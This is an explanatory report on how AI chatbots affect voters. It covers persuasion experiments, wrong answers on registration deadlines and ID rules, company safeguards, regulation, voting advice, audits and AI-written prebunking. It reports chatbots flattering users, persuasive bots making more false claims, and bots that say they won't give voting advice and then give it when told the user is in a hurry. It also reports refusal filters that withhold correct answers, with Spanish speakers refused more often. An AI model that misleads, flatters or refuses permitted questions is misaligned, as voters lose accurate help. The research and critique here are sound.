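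These figures don't isolate questions about how to vote, where a wrong answer could do the most direct harm. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI, found that the political conversations covered public services, courts, taxes and wars as well as elections. Seeking information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for. But more voters may now need help with the rules. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 63% of Americans said it was easy to find out how to register, down from 71% in 2024. The survey doesn't show where the others went for help.

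### Do people believe what chatbots tell them?

The public as a whole is wary of AI as a source of information about candidates. When Change Research asked whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates, 14% of voters chose AI, 36% chose the candidates, 14% rated them equally accurate, and 36% thought neither was accurate. But many of these people don't use chatbots. Among the British voters who had used one for political information, 87% described it as accurate. This is fairly good evidence that they believed what they read, but poor evidence that the answers were right, since people usually ask about things they don't know.

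Experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers can compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two large studies of whether chatbots can change political opinions. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarizes both for Cornell University, where some of the researchers work.

For the *Nature* study, researchers recruited more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 election. Participants rated their support for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before and after chatting for about six minutes with a bot that argued for one of them, chosen at random. When the bots focused on policy, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections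 in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

A shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. If 0 means complete support for Trump and 100 complete support for Harris, a Trump supporter who moves from 15 to 19 will still vote for Trump, and only someone who starts near 50 is likely to switch. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one in 25 American participants reported a changed voting intention, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). These are still large effects for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They also note that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

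The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them to take a particular side on one of 707 issues. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

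The conversations with more factual claims also tended to contain more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 claims, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of claims rose from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25.

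The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions in one chatbot. It would make about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation (29.7% of 22.1 checkable claims), compared with 0.9 (16% of 5.6) in an average conversation. The chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make things up, its false claims became slightly more common, but it was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand said that a model that has to supply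 a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones and add some bad ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes later experiments in which chatbots did well even against people whose job or hobby is persuasion, including four world debating champions.

### Persuading someone is different from answering a question

These experiments studied a different situation from that of a voter who asks ChatGPT for a registration deadline. The researchers gave their bots a side to argue for, and such a bot can choose only the facts that help its case. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and researchers paid the British participants. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to keep up such demanding conversations.

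Some voters have long political conversations with chatbots. NPR reported that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate anyone's political views, but that it could compare candidates by criteria he chose. It later said that it had found less material on the Democratic Senate candidate's immigration policy and had avoided assigning her "generic Democratic positions without evidence." This is very different from a chatbot instructed to win Johnson over, but it could still influence him. Johnson described the chatbot as a people pleaser, and Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces what the user already thinks, leaving the user more confident without having learned much.

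For these reasons, the persuasion experiments probably overstate how much ordinary answers change people's votes. They may also understate how easily a wrong answer can change what someone believes about the rules. A committed Trump supporter can weigh a bot's arguments for Harris against opinions held for years, but someone who has no idea when registration closes may accept "October 28" because they have nothing to compare it with.

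Trust also matters in different ways for persuasion and for answering questions. Waldron describes a third study, in which chatbots' arguments made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories, even when participants thought the chatbot was a human expert. The arguments seem to have worked on their merits, not because people saw AI as an authority. When a chatbot gives a voter a deadline, there is no argument to assess, so the voter has to decide whether to trust the source. People's view of the source can matter even when there is an argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

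The experiments in *Nature* and *Science* recorded whether opinions changed and whether the bots' claims were true, but the published effects don't show how many people came to believe a particular false claim. A person might move toward Harris because of four true claims and forget the false one.

### Do people learn less from a chatbot than from a search engine?

Luettgau and colleagues tested knowledge directly. In their main experiment, 1,147 British participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

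People who researched a topic became more likely to believe the true statements about it and less likely to believe the false ones. Chatbots and search improved their beliefs by about the same amount, but chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated." Most of the study's authors work at the institute, which is a government body, and another works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models tested.

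The experiment found no sign that chatbots were worse than search, but it couldn't establish that the two were equally good. In the researchers' statistical model, the average benefit of researching a topic was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends beyond that range on both sides. The data are therefore compatible with a gap of a third or more of the average benefit, in either direction.

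*AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments in which Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no help, then tested what they had learned about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. They were also confident in what they had learned, which could be a problem when ChatGPT's answer is wrong.

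These results seem to conflict with the finding that persuasive chatbots spread more falsehoods. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of GPT-4o instructions to persuade or to flatter the user's existing views. People learned as much from these versions as from the ordinary one. This may be partly because the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so it may have moved some people toward the truth and others away from it, and the average would partly hide those effects. The participants were also researching a topic, whereas those in the *Science* study were discussing one opinion with a bot that was trying to change it.

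A bigger obstacle to applying these experiments to the UMass findings is the difference in topics. The experiments covered climate change, crime and vaccines, on which a model's training text contains an enormous amount of accurate material. Chatbots do worst on rules that differ by state or have just changed. Nobody in these experiments asked about a registration deadline, so we can't infer that ChatGPT is as good as a search engine for finding one. A search may lead straight to the election office's own page.

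An average can also hide harm to a few voters. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for the registration deadline, and 40 of them already know it. The chatbot gives 94 people the right date and the other six a date that is too late, and everyone believes the answer. The number who know the deadline rises from 40 to 94, but six people may now miss it, and some of them might have had the right date before they asked.

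### From a wrong belief to a lost vote

Evidence about what people do is much weaker. The persuasion and knowledge experiments stopped at what people said they believed or intended.

The British survey comes a little closer, because it asked people whether political information from a chatbot had affected their intention to vote. Among those who had used chatbots for this purpose, 60% reported no effect. Of the other 40%, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote and 21% said it had discouraged them. So about 8% of these users felt discouraged (0.40 × 0.21 ≈ 0.08), which is about 1% of all eligible voters. But people can be discouraged without being misled, and someone who had believed a wrong answer might not have known it was wrong by the time of the survey.

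Wrong answers also differ in how easily a voter can recover from them. A voter sent to an invented polling place loses an hour but can usually still find the right one if there is time. A voter given a deadline that is too late can't recover once the real one has passed. False claims that voting is harder than it is may be the least visible errors. The think tank Demos found chatbots falsely telling voters in the 2026 Scottish election that they needed identification at the polls, according to the newsletter post on British fact-checking. A voter without identification who believed this might have stayed at home.

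To document a case in which a chatbot's wrong answer kept someone from voting, a researcher would need the answer, evidence that the person relied on it, and evidence that they would otherwise have voted. Election offices are unlikely to collect all three. Someone who turns up at the wrong place or after the deadline may complain to an official, but someone who stays at home because of a false rule leaves no trace in the office's records and may never learn that the rule was false. A shortage of reports would therefore be weak evidence that such cases are rare.

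It is possible to work out roughly what the numbers would have to be. If N people want to vote, the number who lose their vote because of a chatbot is

L = N × a × e × b × c

where a is the share who ask a chatbot how to vote, e is the share of those who get an answer that could mislead them, b is the share of those who believe it without checking, and c is the share of believers who then fail to vote as a result. For e, the audit of seven products by Innovating for the Public Good suggests about 6%. The other shares are guesses. If 5% ask, half of the people who get a misleading answer believe it, and one in ten of those lose their vote, then the loss is 150 votes per million (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.1).

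With different guesses, the total could easily be ten times larger or smaller, so 150 isn't an estimate of what happened. The formula is more useful for showing what researchers would have to find out. They have mostly studied e, and they know very little about b and c.

### The case that the fears are overstated

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have greatly overestimated the influence of generative AI on election results. Commentators had predicted disaster for the 2024 elections, but they think it didn't happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI did.

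Their main reason is that mass persuasion is hard with any technology. Voters already have party loyalties, often formed early in life, and identities and interests that affect how they take in new information. Campaigns spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, but studies of campaigning usually find small effects. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another study, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on political knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates. AI-made messages also have to compete for attention with everything else people see.

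The persuasion experiments weaken part of this argument, since a few minutes with a chatbot moved opinions more than advertising usually does. But they measured opinions right after conversations the researchers had arranged, whereas the field experiments measured how real campaigns affected people who could ignore them. Rand accepts that a chatbot can persuade only people who choose to engage with it, and calls this a high bar. Simon and Altay have the stronger argument so far about whether AI has decided elections.

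Jang and colleagues judged the quality of ChatGPT's answers, and their finding doesn't depend on any voter having switched candidates. In the example above, if 80 of the 150 lost votes would have gone to one candidate and 70 to the other, the margin would change by ten votes in a million. That almost certainly wouldn't change the result, but 150 people would still have lost their vote. The split could be more lopsided if the errors fall mainly on one group, such as Spanish speakers, who got worse answers in several tests.

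The reasons Simon and Altay give for why people resist persuasion also don't apply to a wrong date. Party loyalty may stop a Republican from accepting an argument for a Democrat, but it doesn't help them judge whether registration closes on October 21 or October 28. Simon and Altay cite research in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but hardly changed feelings about candidates or voting intentions. False answers could presumably also change what people believe without changing how they vote. Election results would then stay much the same, but voters would be less well informed, which is the kind of harm that concerns the UMass team.

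Simon and Altay's argument is stronger against the broader claim that chatbots' answers damage democracy. They worry that attention to AI distracts from larger threats, including the intimidation of election officials and laws and practices that keep people from voting. They also warn that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. For example, a headline about chatbots misleading voters might lead some readers to doubt an election result that no chatbot affected.

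AP-NORC found that only 34% of Americans trust official certifications of election results a great deal or quite a bit, while 32% trust them a little or not at all. A chatbot that treats a certified result as an open question could plausibly strengthen such doubts, which is why Jang objects to hedging about settled facts. Establishing this would take an experiment. Researchers could show some people a hedging answer about the 2020 election and others a plain one, then compare how much each group trusts the next result. The experiments on persuasion and knowledge tested bots that argued for a side or helped with research, so they don't show whether an evasive answer does harm.

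## What could make chatbots' election answers more reliable?

Jang and colleagues conclude that voluntary industry safeguards fail to protect democratic information environments and that generative AI needs new accountability frameworks. They don't specify a framework in their abstract, but they extend theories about how social media companies govern and moderate content to AI companies. Critics of social media have long asked for independent audits, data access for researchers and legal duties to reduce risks, and other writers have proposed all three for chatbots.

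OpenAI already had election safeguards when the team collected ChatGPT's answers, so the study tested the chatbot with them, at least if the team used the ChatGPT app. The study can support the view that the safeguards weren't enough, but it can't show how much they helped, because that would require a comparison with the same chatbot without them. Cen and colleagues, who followed 12 models through the campaign, also thought it unclear how well the announced safeguards worked in practice.

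### Sending voters to official websites

On January 15, 2024, OpenAI (2024) pledged that ChatGPT would direct people to CanIVote.org when they asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. The National Association of Secretaries of State runs the site, which sends visitors to their state's election pages.

Anthropic followed in February 2024 with a notice in Claude that pointed to TurboVote, a voter information service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised a TurboVote banner on Claude.ai for the 2026 midterms whenever someone asked about voter registration, polling places, election dates or their ballot. The model doesn't write the banner, so it can't put a wrong address there. But the model's answer also appears, and a voter may read a wrong deadline in it and ignore the banner.

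Ten days after OpenAI's pledge, the AI Democracy Projects asked GPT-4 their 26 questions, and Angwin and colleagues report that none of its answers mentioned CanIVote.org. But the pledge covered ChatGPT, and the testers used OpenAI's interface for programmers. Anthropic said its notice wouldn't appear through its own interface for programmers either, and that it was exploring how to add something similar. A voter using another company's app may therefore get a model's answers without its maker's safeguards.

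After the election, OpenAI reported that about a million ChatGPT responses had sent people to CanIVote.org in the month before it. On election day and the day after, about 2 million responses encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. OpenAI didn't say how many voting questions ChatGPT received, so we can't tell how often it referred people to CanIVote.org when it should have. The rate would be about nine in ten if it received 1.1 million such questions that month, but one in ten if it received 10 million. The count also doesn't show whether the rest of each response was correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* adds that OpenAI gave only vague replies to repeated questions about ChatGPT's error rates in ordinary searches.

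A link costs the voter an extra step, and few people take it. According to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026), research has shown that people are very unlikely to click source links after reading an AI summary in search results. Democracy Works supplies election data to AI companies, so it has an interest in chatbots answering directly, but the point matters for any safeguard that relies on links. If a share e of answers is wrong, and a share k of users open the link and find the mistake, the share of users left with a wrong answer is

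e × (1 − k)

If a chatbot gets 10% of its election answers wrong and 5% of users check the answer by following a link it provides, 9.5% of users are still left with a wrong answer, so the link hardly helps. Giving the link instead of an answer would protect people much better.

### Refusing election questions

In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict the kinds of election questions its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, and its experimental AI search would answer. Companies usually do this with a filter that checks each question and returns a standard message if it detects an election topic.

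The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a study of three German state elections in September 2024. The researchers wrote 817 prompts on 14 topics and collected 598,717 responses from Copilot, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o between July 29 and September 30. They told the companies what they had found around the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on September 1, then checked for changes before Brandenburg voted on September 22. Only Microsoft's Copilot changed, from blocking about 35% of election questions in August to about 80% by the end of the study.

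Its filter still blocked some prompts about candidates and parties only 2% of the time, perhaps because a word like "ballot" is easy to recognize, whereas a local candidate can share a name with many other people. AlgorithmWatch thinks candidates need particular protection because they suffer if a chatbot invents a scandal about them. Models with little information about a candidate sometimes combined facts about several people with the same name. They also invented names for Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, a party that had formed only that January.

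Gemini shows why a company might have its chatbot refuse election questions, and how easily that safeguard can be missing. It blocked these questions in a web browser so effectively that ordinary users were unlikely to see its mistakes. But it did answer them through the interface for programmers, where 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. The equivalent figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were about 30% and 14%.

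When a chatbot refuses to answer, voters lose the correct answers too. Copilot made clear factual errors in about 5% to 10% of the answers it gave. If its blocked answers would have been about as good, a filter that blocks 80 of 100 questions would prevent four to eight false answers and withhold more than 70 without a clear error. For Gemini, blocking 100 questions would have prevented 45 to 60 inaccurate answers. Refusing is therefore reasonable for a model that is often wrong, but harder to justify as the model improves.

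In the October 2026 test of seven products, Spanish speakers were more than twice as likely as English speakers to get a refusal, an error message or no answer to a voting question. They could look elsewhere, but a refusal without a link doesn't help them work out which of the roughly 10,000 offices and authorities that run US elections has the right page.

AlgorithmWatch recommends that chatbots direct people to reliable information written by humans instead of summarizing it. It considers general advice to "check information" a poor safeguard, because many people use a chatbot precisely to get an easy answer. Following this recommendation would prevent most errors about voting rules, but it would also remove much of the reason for asking a chatbot. The recommendation also seems too strict for a simple question such as the date of the election, which a good model can answer correctly nearly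 every time.

### Giving the model current information

A chatbot can avoid some outdated answers by searching the web before it replies, but the model usually has to decide that a search is necessary. Before the midterms, Anthropic tested how often its models searched, using more than 200 questions about candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races, each worded in three ways. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. They answered the remaining questions from their training data alone.

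These results show only that Claude usually looked for up-to-date information, though Anthropic takes them to mean that users consistently get it. In ISD's June test, 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's English answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete. ISD asked harder questions, and the two tests may have used different settings, so the figures don't conflict. But to know whether voters get the right deadline, a company has to grade the answers as well as count the searches.

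When a chatbot searches the web, the reliability of its answer depends largely on the sources it finds. In its study of the 2024 UK election, the Reuters Institute found that when chatbots gave sources, they linked mostly to news sites and less often to official sources. A news report may be the best source for checking a rumor about a candidate, but it is a weaker source for a registration deadline, because an article from the last election can look much like one about the current election. Searching also makes answers slower and leaves the user with links to check.

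Chatbots can answer more reliably if they are given a database that someone keeps up to date. Staff at Democracy Works collect voting rules from state and local officials, check them and watch for changes. They put the information into a standard form because each election office publishes it differently. When a voter asks a question, the chatbot's software can request the entry for the relevant place and election.

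Democracy Works describes three arrangements with AI companies. If a voter asks when their mail ballot is due, one chatbot might use the database to give the date, another might send the voter to TurboVote, and a third might give the date and link to TurboVote for the next step. Web search often goes wrong when the model has to choose between an old page and a new one, and the database removes that choice. The chatbot can still fail if it requests the wrong state's entry or leaves an exception out of its answer.

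In announcing the partnership with OpenAI, Democracy Works' chief executive, Luis Lozada, said that it "ensures accurate and reliable election information will be available on demand". A good database can do that, but none of the 2026 tests compared the same chatbot's answers with and without the database. Several companies would also depend on one supplier. If the database contained a wrong deadline, ChatGPT and Google could both repeat it, and a voter who checked one against the other would think the date was confirmed.

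### What the companies promised for the midterms

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used Democracy Works in 2026, according to Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and, for Google, Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026).

| Company | Information about how to vote | Election results | Test results in the announcement |
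|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data in ChatGPT's answers, with links to official sources | Live vote counts from the Associated Press | None |
| Google | Data from state and local governments and Democracy Works in Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app | Live results from the Associated Press | None |
| Anthropic | A TurboVote banner on Claude.ai, plus web search | Web search | Political balance, response to misuse and how often Claude searched |

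The timing may have reduced the benefit. OpenAI announced on October 20 that its Democracy Works data was live across languages, the day after Pennsylvania's registration deadline for the midterms. The data may have been available in ChatGPT earlier, but a safeguard for registration deadlines is most useful in September and early October.

Anthropic published more test results than the other two companies. Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for treating political viewpoints evenly, and Opus 4.7 scored 95%. Anthropic also gave the models 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating civic engagement material. Opus handled all 600 appropriately, and Sonnet 99.8%. These tests are worth running, but a model could pass every one and still give a voter the wrong deadline. None of the three announcements includes an accuracy rate for ordinary voting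 questions. Publishing one, along with the questions and reference answers, would have been more useful to voters.

Other parts of the policies deal with deliberate deception, not honest errors. OpenAI bans political ads on its platform and doesn't let people use its products to mass-produce campaign messages. ChatGPT also turns images of election interference into cartoons so that people are less likely to mistake them for photographs. According to Richardson, Google requires political advertisers to disclose digitally altered content and YouTube creators to disclose AI content.

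### What the law requires in Europe and the UK

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it likes, which is one reason to want legal duties. The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes some on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their owners must assess the risks their services pose to elections, take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year.

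Before the 2024 European Parliament election, Democracy Reporting International said its results suggested that companies weren't meeting these duties, including proper risk assessment, testing and training, for their chatbots.

This argument is strongest for a chatbot inside a very large search engine, because the search engine's owner has to assess the whole service, and weaker for a chatbot that people use on its own. Lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly for companies that store, rank and spread what other people have said, and a model that composes answers from its training data doesn't clearly fit that description. Even where the law applies, it doesn't make each wrong answer illegal. A company could comply by testing its chatbot and fixing what it reasonably could, while some voters still got the wrong date.

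The EU's AI Act covers chatbots more directly. It requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and it places stricter duties on systems intended to influence how people vote. Those duties usually wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that gives a wrong registration deadline, because nobody built it to influence votes. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks to society, but scattered errors about local voting rules may not count as such a risk.

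In the UK, the think tank Demos urged the government in 2026 to close what it saw as a gap in regulation. Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, an AI companion app, and found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses, though reliability varied widely between products. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* lists some of the errors, including a wrong election date, an invented candidate and made-up scandals about expenses and nepotism. The Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, also called for new controls that year.

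In March, *UK elections bill set to be next vehicle for AI, online safety* (Hersey, 2026) reported that UK lawmakers would try to amend the government's elections bill to require content labels and controls on platforms' algorithms. Labels could help people recognize a deepfake, and controls on algorithms could limit how far a false post spreads. Neither would correct a chatbot that tells voters they need identification when they don't. A rule for chatbots would have to cover their answers, for example by requiring companies to test them against official information before each election.

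Elsewhere, election rules for AI have often been weak. In *Protecting democracy*, Kalsnes and Schia (2026) compared guidelines, codes of conduct and legal texts, some voluntary and some mandatory, that 11 countries introduced in 2024. They found that these measures reflected different ideas of what threatens an election, and were often hard to enforce, inconsistent and unclear about what counts as harmful. Fear of manipulated images, audio and video prompted much of this work, so unintentional chatbot errors were not its main target.

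### The United States and free speech

OpenAI supports two bills in the US Senate. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates for election purposes. OpenAI had already endorsed a bill of that name in May 2024, and more than two years later Congress still hadn't passed it. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

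Neither bill would make OpenAI responsible if ChatGPT gave a wrong deadline. A deadline isn't content about a candidate, and OpenAI wouldn't be distributing the error knowingly. The guidelines would apply to election offices, not AI companies. OpenAI can therefore support both bills without taking on any new responsibility for the accuracy of its voting answers.

A law that did create such a duty would face objections under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. False statements don't automatically lose that protection. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Voting rules are a narrower subject, and in 2018 the Court wrote that it did not doubt states could ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. But that reasoning depends on intent, and a company whose chatbot gives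 voters the wrong date usually doesn't intend to mislead them.

Congress or a state could instead make companies liable for wrong answers regardless of intent. Cautious companies would then probably refuse all election questions, and voters would lose the correct answers along with the wrong ones. Someone would also have to decide which answers are wrong. An official source can settle a question about Ohio's registration deadline. It is much riskier to let officials decide whether a chatbot's description of a disputed voting law is misleading, because they may have written or defended that law.

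These objections are weaker against a law that would require companies to test their chatbots on questions with settled answers, such as deadlines and identification rules, and publish the results. The government wouldn't be dictating answers to questions that people reasonably dispute. Companies might still sue, since social media companies have challenged laws that require them to publish reports on how they handle content.

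Jang and colleagues distinguish between sorting speech and producing it, a difference that may affect whether a company is liable for a chatbot's false answer. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from most lawsuits over content that someone else provided. It gives a social network a strong defense if the network shows a user's false post about a deadline, but it is less clear that the law protects a company whose own model wrote the false sentence. A voter who sued would still have to prove that the answer caused them to lose their vote.

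### Should chatbots advise people whom to vote for?

Unlike a deadline, a chatbot's recommendation of a candidate can't be checked against an official answer, and some authorities oppose such recommendations. The Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice in the October 2025 parliamentary election, and in March 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving it.

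*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) argues that Brazil went too far. People need some political knowledge to use a party's detailed platform. Even websites such as Vote Compass, which match a user's views to parties, mostly attract people who are already educated and interested in politics. A chatbot can explain an issue at whatever level the user needs, at any hour and without judging them. Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so.

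This case is plausible, but it depends on chatbots reaching people whom other sources don't. The evidence for that from the May 2026 US poll is mixed. Young people were more likely than older people to plan to ask a chatbot about candidates, but undecided voters were less likely to do so than committed voters.

The main argument for a ban is that the advice can be poor. When the Dutch authority tested popular chatbots, the chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and left out much of the political center. In a follow-up study before the municipal elections of March 2026, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local parties. Erikson also worries that companies that earn money from ads may want to place sponsored political content in conversations. OpenAI currently prohibits political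 ads, but it could change that policy.

A ban on voting advice may also be hard to enforce. Many chatbots already say they can't give such advice and then give it, as NPR found when its reporters said they were in a hurry. A comparison of two candidates on the issues a user cares about may be very close to a recommendation, and a rule against such comparisons would also block a lot of useful information.

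Erikson would let chatbots give voting advice, subject to rules. Platforms, including chatbots, would have to show users when and how someone had targeted them with a political ad. Large platforms responded to a similar EU disclosure law by refusing all political ads there, so Erikson suggests that governments work with companies on how to comply. Companies would also have to write policies on elections and voting advice, and independent auditors would examine both the policies and the advice.

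Auditors could run this kind of audit without deciding how anyone should vote. They could invent the same number of voters for each party and take those voters' opinions from the party's own program. If there were 15 parties, a chatbot that matched every voter correctly would recommend each party to about 7% of them. If it recommended one party to 30%, it would be matching some of them incorrectly, whatever the auditors thought of that party. Real voters agree with different parties on different issues, so a good result would be reassuring but not conclusive.

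### Auditors need access

Independent audits work only if auditors can test what voters use. Companies have objected to several of the tests described earlier because the researchers used interfaces for programmers, but the researchers often had little choice. AlgorithmWatch, for example, could collect answers automatically from the Copilot chatbot, but technical limits kept it from doing the same with Gemini and ChatGPT.

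Microsoft also gave the researchers some data on how people used Copilot. The data showed clear spikes of a few thousand queries, probably about the elections, over the four days around each one, but not whether people were deciding how to vote or looking for the results. AlgorithmWatch found the process uncertain and had little chance to ask for more data after seeing the first batch. Even so, Microsoft was the only company that worked with the researchers and the only one whose safeguards improved during the study. One case can't prove that access caused the improvement, but it shows that a cooperative company can improve its safeguards within weeks.

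Who pays for an audit also matters. Erikson would prefer a politically independent agency to oversee audits, but some countries, such as Canada, don't have a suitable one. Until they do, governments or companies could fund universities and civil society groups to do the audits and give them data. Companies could also hire their own auditors, which is quicker to set up but gives the auditors a reason to please the company. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required independent audits of AI models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

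Most voters would never read an audit. Erikson expects them to hear about bad results from the news, as they did in the Netherlands, and expects companies to improve to keep their users. The Washington Post's voter guide test similarly led Amazon to pause Alexa's ability to make guides. But a reporter's test is a one-off, and a law could require such tests before every election, early enough to fix the errors.

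### Warning voters about rumors in advance

AI can also help people resist false claims about elections. Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and explaining why it is false before they encounter it. Researchers compare it to a vaccine, because people see a weakened form of the claim along with the facts. Fact-checkers can write prebunking articles by hand, but writing one for every new rumor takes expertise and time. Linegar, Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the articles instead.

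Savat describes the experiment, which the team registered in advance and ran in two waves before the 2024 US election. The first wave included 4,293 registered voters recruited by the polling company YouGov. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five rumors about voter fraud, voter rolls, election hacking, voting machines or the "blue shift". The blue shift is the tendency of later-counted ballots, many of them mailed, to favor Democrats, which some people take as a sign of cheating.

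Some participants first read a short AI-written article that addressed their rumor. The others read a neutral article about how remote work affects urban planning. Both groups then read an article promoting the rumor, which the researchers had adapted from one published by the right-wing news site Breitbart.

Confidence in the rumor rose by an average of 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had read the neutral article, and fell slightly among those who had read the prebunking article. The difference between the groups was a little more than 0.43 points, or about 4% of the scale, and a smaller difference remained a week later. The effect of this one short article was modest, and it held up against professionally written misinformation.

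Once experts had refined the model's instructions, its articles were no less effective than those that got additional human review. Skipping that review would make the method fast enough for a campaign, and the team has put a demonstration online that drafts articles from trusted facts. The researchers still think, rightly, that human experts are essential for developing the method, because a model that invents a detail in a prebunking article would be spreading misinformation.

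In the experiment, people always read the warning right before the rumor. In an actual campaign, the people most likely to believe a rumor may never open an article that contradicts it, and others may read one weeks too early. The five rumors were also of types that come back in most elections, so experts could gather the facts in advance. They would have much less time to do that for a false story about one county's ballots on election morning.

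Prebunking changes what voters believe about rumors but doesn't correct a chatbot's own mistakes. Someone who has read a good article about voting machines may be less likely to believe a false story about them. If ChatGPT then gives that person last year's registration deadline, the article won't help them notice the mistake. Nobody can warn voters about that error beforehand either, because the wrong date may differ between conversations. A chatbot that searches the web might use a published prebunking article to answer a question about the rumor, but a wrong deadline has to be fixed in the model or in the information it looks up.
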